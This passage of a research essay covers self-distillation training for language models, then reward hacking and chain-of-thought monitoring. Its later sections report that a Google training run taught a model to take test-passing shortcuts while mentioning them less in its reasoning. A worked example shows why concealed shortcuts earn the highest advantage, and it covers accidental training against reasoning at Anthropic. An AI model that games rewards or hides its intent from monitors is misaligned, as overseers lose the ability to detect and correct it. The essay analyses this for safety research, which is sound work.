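The method also needs a model that can use the feedback. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Combining the self-distillation and GRPO advantages helped a weak model but slightly hurt a stronger one, so it isn't obvious that Cursor's combination is better than either part alone.

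*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used an example answer as the teacher's extra information. The example raised the teacher's share of correct tool calls from 42 to 100 percent, so the student could learn from it. The method outperformed ordinary imitation of the examples, but the paper did not compare it with a reward for the whole response.

### Hints for agents

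Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, came closest to measuring how a hint affects a wrong tool call. They trained agents to handle customer requests in a simulated store. After each attempt, the model read the whole conversation and wrote a short diagnosis of each turn. The teacher then received the diagnosis for one turn at a time.

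In one conversation, the agent should have asked for the customer's name, but it invented one and called a tool that looks up customers by name and postal code. The tool returned "user not found". A teacher that read only this message concentrated the correction on the invented name. When the teacher was given the diagnosis, the correction moved to the choice of tool. The table shows how the divergence between student and teacher was distributed across all turns in which the agent called the wrong tool.

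| Teacher's extra information | Tool name | Arguments | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 2.2% | 39.8% | 58.0% |
| Diagnosis | 37.6% | 9.1% | 53.3% |

An error message shows where a mistake surfaced, which may not be where the model made it. Even with the diagnosis, more than half of the divergence was in the reasoning before the tool call, so a hint about one tool still changes much of the turn.

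A 4-billion-parameter model trained with diagnoses completed 34.9 percent of the store's tasks, compared with 33.2 percent with GRPO, 30.4 percent with tool output alone and 27.2 percent before training. The lead over GRPO is small, but the method needed one-eighth as many rollouts and about half the computing time.

Giving the teacher more information made it worse. When its context contained a complete successful conversation, the student's success rate fell to 22.5 percent, below the untrained model's. Liu and colleagues explain that this teacher favored actions that matched the demonstration, whether or not they suited the student's situation. A hint limited to one turn avoids this problem because it contains no later actions to copy.

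One of the researchers checked 75 hints and found 17.3 percent incorrect and 14.7 percent useless. A bad hint shifts the teacher's probabilities on one turn, but the student never has to reproduce the hint. When the researchers trained the model to imitate the corrected actions directly, its success rate reached only 29.1 percent. Cursor's list of tools should be more reliable than these diagnoses, since a program can generate it.

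A hint also fails if the model ignores it, because the teacher's probabilities then stay close to the student's. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, inserted reminders into a small coding agent's runs just after it made an error. The agent followed 45.8 percent of them. After supervised training that included 2,000 examples of following reminders, it followed 77.1 percent. The researchers began self-distillation only after this training.

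### Generic and input-specific credit

A hint can change a token's probability for reasons unrelated to the mistake. A reminder might make the model's tone more formal or its answer shorter, and the student would learn that too. Zhao and colleagues found that connecting words typical of a reasoning style often differed more between student and teacher than mathematical terms did. They capped each possible token's contribution to the loss, which prevented accuracy from collapsing during training.

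Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, examined what these token advantages measure. They assume that the model's predictions with and without feedback are consistent with a single probability distribution. Under that assumption, the advantages of all tokens in a response add up to

log(P(feedback | question, response) / P(feedback | question))

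A token therefore receives credit if it makes the feedback more predictable. It can do this by helping to answer the question or by belonging to a style associated with such feedback regardless of the question. In a programming example, stock openings such as "To solve this problem efficiently" received as much credit as the choice of algorithm.

To separate the two sources, a method called CREDIT keeps the response and feedback but replaces the question with an unrelated one. If the teacher still gives a token a high probability, that token's credit is generic. CREDIT subtracts a tenth of the token's log-probability under the unrelated question. The table shows this calculation for two tokens with made-up probabilities.

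| Token | Student | Teacher | Teacher, unrelated question | Original credit | Corrected credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| import | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| swap | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.41 | 1.10 |

"Swap" and "import" both became one and a half times as likely with the feedback, so they start with the same credit. After the correction, "swap", which makes sense only for this problem, has more than twice as much credit as "import". In the researchers' example, the correction also lowered the credit for "median", which was part of a wrong approach.

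They compared the methods on four science subjects and a set of tool calls.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, all five | Qwen3-8B, tool calls | OLMo-3-7B, all five | OLMo-3-7B, tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.4% | 69.7% | 54.6% | 64.4% |
| Self-distillation | 66.0% | 68.0% | 63.8% | 61.5% |
| CREDIT | 67.0% | 70.4% | 68.2% | 67.4% |

The evidence that generic credit exists is stronger than the evidence that removing it helps much. Plain self-distillation fell below GRPO on tool calls for both models, and the correction reversed this, but the tool test has only 68 requests and each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. More than half of OLMo's average gain from the correction comes from biology. On programming contests, the correction raised accuracy from 48.1 to 49.8 percent.

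Removing too much of it does harm. When the researchers increased the subtracted share from a tenth to half, the question-specific part of the signal shrank during training and accuracy fell. They also warn that pairing feedback with an unrelated question may give the teacher a kind of text that was rare in its training.

Generic credit is sometimes correct. A list of available tools applies to every request, so a preference for the tools on it should too. CREDIT could weaken training on this preference because "read_file" may stay likely when the question changes. For Cursor's method, inserting the same list at turns where the call was already valid would be a better control. Changes in tone or length that also appear at those turns come from the list rather than the error.

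### Lost expressions of doubt

The clearest evidence of harm comes from mathematics. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted uses of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, used these words about 183 times per response when its prompt contained no solution and about 9 times when it contained a full one. With the solution, its responses were also one-seventh as long.

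A teacher model that is given the solution tends to write confidently, and the student learns this style without having the solution. After self-distillation with full solutions, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40 percent, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0 percent. The drop was smaller when the teacher received only the final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning that led to it.

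Shorter responses alone could have caused the decline, so the researchers tested the words directly. During GRPO training, they gave each of the ten words an advantage of at most −0.5, even in correct answers. Responses became shorter and accuracy dropped, though less than under self-distillation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the list missed other ways of expressing doubt.

This experiment is one of the few direct tests of a token-level penalty on words that are often useful. Penalizing every "wait" made the model worse at mathematics, though this doesn't show that every "wait" was useful. Under self-distillation, nobody had chosen those words as targets.

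A related experiment in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) trained five models on their own correct solutions with expressions of doubt suppressed. All five did worse on AIME 2024, and the largest fell from 80.0 to 43.3 percent.

Hübotter and colleagues had reported the opposite for chemistry, where self-distillation made answers both shorter and more accurate. One of their GRPO responses contained "Wait" 25 times and the phrase "I'm going in circles". Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of problems. The chemistry questions fall into six main types, which appear in both training and testing. The mathematics training covered about 14,000 different problems and the model was tested on others, where doubt is more useful because the problems are unfamiliar.

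Zhao and colleagues' gains in mathematics are harder to reconcile with this decline. Their cap on style words may have protected expressions of doubt, but neither study tests that explanation separately. Cursor's tool list is probably less risky than a full solution because it doesn't reveal how to complete the programming task. A hint asking for more concise communication could carry more risk.

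### Learning to consult the list

A penalty alone doesn't indicate which tools exist, but a hint that lists them does. What the student can learn from the hint depends on whether the list was already in its context. Cursor's word "Reminder" suggests that it was. If so, the student can learn to consult the list, which would also work with a different set of tools. Otherwise, the student can only memorize names.

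One could test whether the trained model has learned to avoid the name "open_file" by adding it to the list and checking whether the model calls it when appropriate. None of these experiments included this test, so the best evidence on legitimate use comes from the expressions of doubt, and it is unfavorable.

The evidence that related errors decline is stronger. Luo and colleagues counted four types of error on 200 coding tasks, including ignored error messages and careless edits. The total fell from 446 before training to 378 after supervised training on code and to 222 after the full procedure, and every type declined by at least 43 percent. But the procedure also imitated successful runs, and its loss covered every turn of the failed ones, so we can't attribute the reduction to the local hints alone. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on store requests also improved on airline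 bookings, from 12.0 to 19.6 percent, compared with 17.8 percent for GRPO.

The teacher determines what replaces the wrong token, so the student picks up the teacher's habits along with its corrections. Shenfeld and colleagues found that students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." because the teacher's prompt had included a text, even though their own had not. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely removed these openings.

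Results also differ on which direction of KL divergence works better as the loss. After 50 steps, Zhao and colleagues reached 43.9 percent on AIME 2025 with KL(q ‖ p) and 37.5 percent with KL(p ‖ q). Luo and colleagues' coding agents did slightly better with KL(p ‖ q), scoring 47.9 percent compared with 46.7 percent for KL(q ‖ p).

Other abilities changed little on average. The MMLU score of Liu and colleagues' model changed by no more than a tenth of a point. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, the average score on four unrelated tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 percent with self-distillation and to 41.8 percent with GRPO. The largest drop was in creative writing, from 13.7 to 11.1 percent after training on programming contests.

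## A penalty that reached a model's written reasoning

Kim and colleagues penalized "wait" and "hmm", words that helped a model solve problems, and the model used them less often. In October 2026, Google described a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning, where it penalized words that let a reader see that the model was cheating. By the end of training, the model wrote about shortcuts much less often but seems to have taken more of them.

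Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task it was meant for. Suppose a coding model has to write a function that sorts lists, and a program checks the function on three lists. The model can pass the check by writing a real sorting function or by writing one that recognizes the three lists and returns stored answers.

### Google's training run

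Cheng (2026) quotes the results from section 3.4.5.2 of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts. The researchers analyzed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to shortcuts | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
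| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

The 61 percent drop in the first row is not a drop in the number of shortcuts the model admitted to. If the number of shortcuts rose in step with the solution features, from 100 at the start to 126 at the end, the model mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, a drop of 10 percent, while the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. If the mentioned shortcuts had fallen by 61 percent, the last row would imply that all shortcuts had fallen by almost half, which doesn't fit the second row. Perhaps the first row fell further because the model described its shortcuts more briefly, or wrote less about shortcuts that it considered and then rejected.

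The model also still mentioned 63.6 percent of its shortcuts at the end, so it had learned to leave them out only some of the time.

### Two ways to avoid the penalty

Text about a shortcut triggered the penalty, but the trainers wanted to reduce the shortcuts themselves. The model could avoid the penalty by solving the task properly or by taking the shortcut without writing about it, and only the second option kept the reward that the shortcut earned.

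A calculation with made-up numbers shows which of them training favors. Honest attempts at the sorting task pass the check half the time, and shortcuts always pass. Passing earns 1 point. A grader deducts 1 point if it notices a shortcut, which it can do only if the reasoning mentions it. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward over all responses.

| Response | Share of responses | Advantage, reasoning visible | Advantage, reasoning hidden |
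|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 60% | +0.15 | −0.20 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 35% | −0.35 | +0.30 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 5% | +0.65 | +0.30 |

When the grader sees the reasoning, the penalty helps somewhat at first because honest attempts have a positive advantage, though unmentioned shortcuts have a much larger one. Once the mentioned shortcuts are gone, the advantage of honest attempts turns negative. For example, if 90 percent of attempts are honest and 10 percent are unmentioned shortcuts, the honest attempts have an advantage of −0.05 and the shortcuts +0.45. Raising the penalty from 1 point to 2 wouldn't help, because unmentioned shortcuts would still get the highest reward.

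Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the pressure against mentioning shortcuts, since a shortcut now has the same advantage whether or not the reasoning mentions it. It doesn't make the model honest, because shortcuts still earn more than real attempts. Making the model honest requires checking the code itself. In this example, honest attempts earn the most only if that check catches more than half of all shortcuts.

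The penalties for wrong steps in mathematics also fell on written reasoning, but a miscalculation is part of the solution, so the model has to replace it to reach the right answer. A statement that the function will return stored answers is only evidence of the fault, and training can remove it without changing the function.

### Which tokens lost probability

Google attributes the drop in mentions to "direct thought pressure", but it's unclear from the results Cheng quotes whether the penalty was applied to particular words, all of the reasoning or the whole response. The run is therefore evidence about a badly chosen trigger, but not about whether a more precisely placed penalty would have worked better.

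If the trainers used one score per response, as in GRPO, the penalty fell on the solution as well as the reasoning. One might expect this to discourage the shortcut directly. But the probability of each token depends on the text before it, so the log-probability of a response splits into two parts:

log p(response) = log p(reasoning) + log p(solution | reasoning)

Lowering the second part makes the model less likely to return stored answers after it has written that it will. The penalty can also affect the probability of returning them after reasoning that doesn't mention the plan, but only through shared parameters, just as a penalty on "Sydney" as the capital can affect a sentence about the opera house. Each time the model takes the shortcut without mentioning it and passes the check, training directly raises that probability.

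A narrower penalty, applied only to the terms for shortcuts, could have been worse because it would not have discouraged the stored answers at all. In translation, marking the exact words at fault kept harmless words from losing probability, but here the marked words would have been the harmless part of the response.

### One run and one comparison

Mentions fell when the penalty could reach the reasoning and stayed roughly constant when it couldn't, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The comparison run supports only this narrow conclusion, and Google's wording is equally narrow.

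It is less clear that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts. Cheng's post does not include the model's shortcut rate in the comparison run. Reinforcement learning can make shortcuts more common whenever they earn a reward, as the hidden-reasoning column in the example shows, so the 26 percent rise might have happened without any pressure on the reasoning.

The rise in the unmentioned share is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model announces a shortcut in 40 percent of its responses and then takes it 90 percent of the time, but takes a shortcut in only 10 percent of its other responses. Shortcuts then occur in 42 percent of responses, and 14 percent of them are unmentioned. If a penalty reduces the announcements to 15 percent of responses and changes nothing else, shortcuts fall to 22 percent of responses, but the unmentioned share rises to 39 percent. A successful penalty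 could thus have produced nearly the same jump as the one Google found. The rise in solution features is evidence against this reading, but its strength depends on how well those features identify shortcuts. For instance, a function that handles an empty list separately may look a little like one that recognizes test cases.

Chance variation within the run probably doesn't explain the gap between 11.2 and 36.4 percent, which would be more than four standard errors even if Google had examined only 100 shortcuts at the start and 100 at the end. But a second run with a different random seed could have turned out differently, and we can't estimate by how much from one run, however many samples we take. Google also analyzed an existing run instead of designing a pair of runs for the purpose, and two "comparable" runs may differ in more than what the grader was shown.

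Other causes, such as practice, could make a model stop mentioning its shortcuts. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), two leaders of a safety team at Google DeepMind, write that reasoning tends to be unfaithful on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need it to get the right answer. A shortcut may become easy after the model has taken it many times, so the model no longer needs to write out the plan. But the model in the comparison run kept mentioning its shortcuts, which is evidence against practice being the whole explanation, unless that model had less practice with them.

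Another possible cause is a KL penalty toward the original model. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that openly available models trained with a KL penalty learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described real attempts to solve the problem. One plausible reason is that the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so writing about it moved the trained model further from the original and increased the penalty. If Google's two runs used the same KL penalty, it can't explain the difference between them, but it could have contributed to the rise within the first run.

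*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that penalties on final answers can change a model's written reasoning even when the grader can't see that reasoning.

Several pairs of runs would settle most of these questions. The runs in each pair would start from the same model and use the same tasks, differing only in the grader's access to the reasoning. The researchers would then have to identify shortcuts from the solutions alone and compare how many shortcuts, and how many mentions of them, each run produced.

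### Where the words belong

For most penalized words, checking whether the model still uses them legitimately requires looking at other contexts, such as sentences about the opera house for "Sydney". Here, the penalized context was itself legitimate, because a model that takes a shortcut should mention it in its reasoning. The 61 percent drop therefore includes text that the trainers had good reason to keep.

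A model can also use these terms when it rejects a shortcut, for instance when it notes that returning stored answers would pass the tests but wouldn't sort anything. A drop in the terms' overall frequency doesn't show whether the model lost this use or stopped using them to confess. If it lost both uses, the penalty may have removed some of the reasoning that kept it from cheating. To test this, one could ask the model before and after training to review another program that returns stored answers, and compare how often it points out the problem.

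The results Cheng quotes also don't cover unrelated text or accuracy on tasks that offer no shortcut, so they don't establish the penalty's wider effects.

### Company policies

Shah and Farquhar of Google DeepMind describe written reasoning as a very useful tool worth preserving. On difficult tasks, a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer, so the reasoning has to contain relevant information. Models also tend to reason in ordinary language because they first learned from human text. As long as both are true, people can use the reasoning to monitor a model and investigate why it misbehaved. The team has developed a framework for deciding when training can safely optimize the reasoning, so it doesn't regard all such training as equally harmful.

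OpenAI had recommended in 2025 that developers not put strong optimization pressure on reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Chain of Thought Monitoring*, penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" may improve performance for a while, but most misbehavior continues and the model hides its intent. The recommendation does not rule out weak pressure, and OpenAI hoped that later research would find a way to train reasoning without this drawback.

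A developer can decide to avoid such pressure and still apply it by accident, as Anthropic did. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8 percent of training episodes. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate error had exposed less than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic apparently hadn't made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning of Opus 4, an older model.

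In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It doesn't consider them a significant safety risk for a model of that capability, but writes that more capable models would require greater rigor.

Exposing a model's reasoning to a grader doesn't always penalize it, because the grader may ignore the reasoning or reward it for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Redwood Research thinks training probably made Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning, but one of its researchers guesses that the accidental exposures weren't the main cause. He suspects that the models don't distinguish strongly between the reasoning and the answer, so training on the answers also shapes the reasoning.

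Redwood Research also proposes a simple test for whether reasoning can trigger a reward or penalty. Developers change only the reasoning in a finished response, run the reward function again and check whether the score changes by more than its normal random variation. Reading 100 random samples of the reward function's input would also almost certainly have revealed an error that affected 8 percent of episodes, since the chance of missing it is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same number of samples would have had at most a 1 percent chance of revealing the error that affected less than 0.01 percent of episodes.
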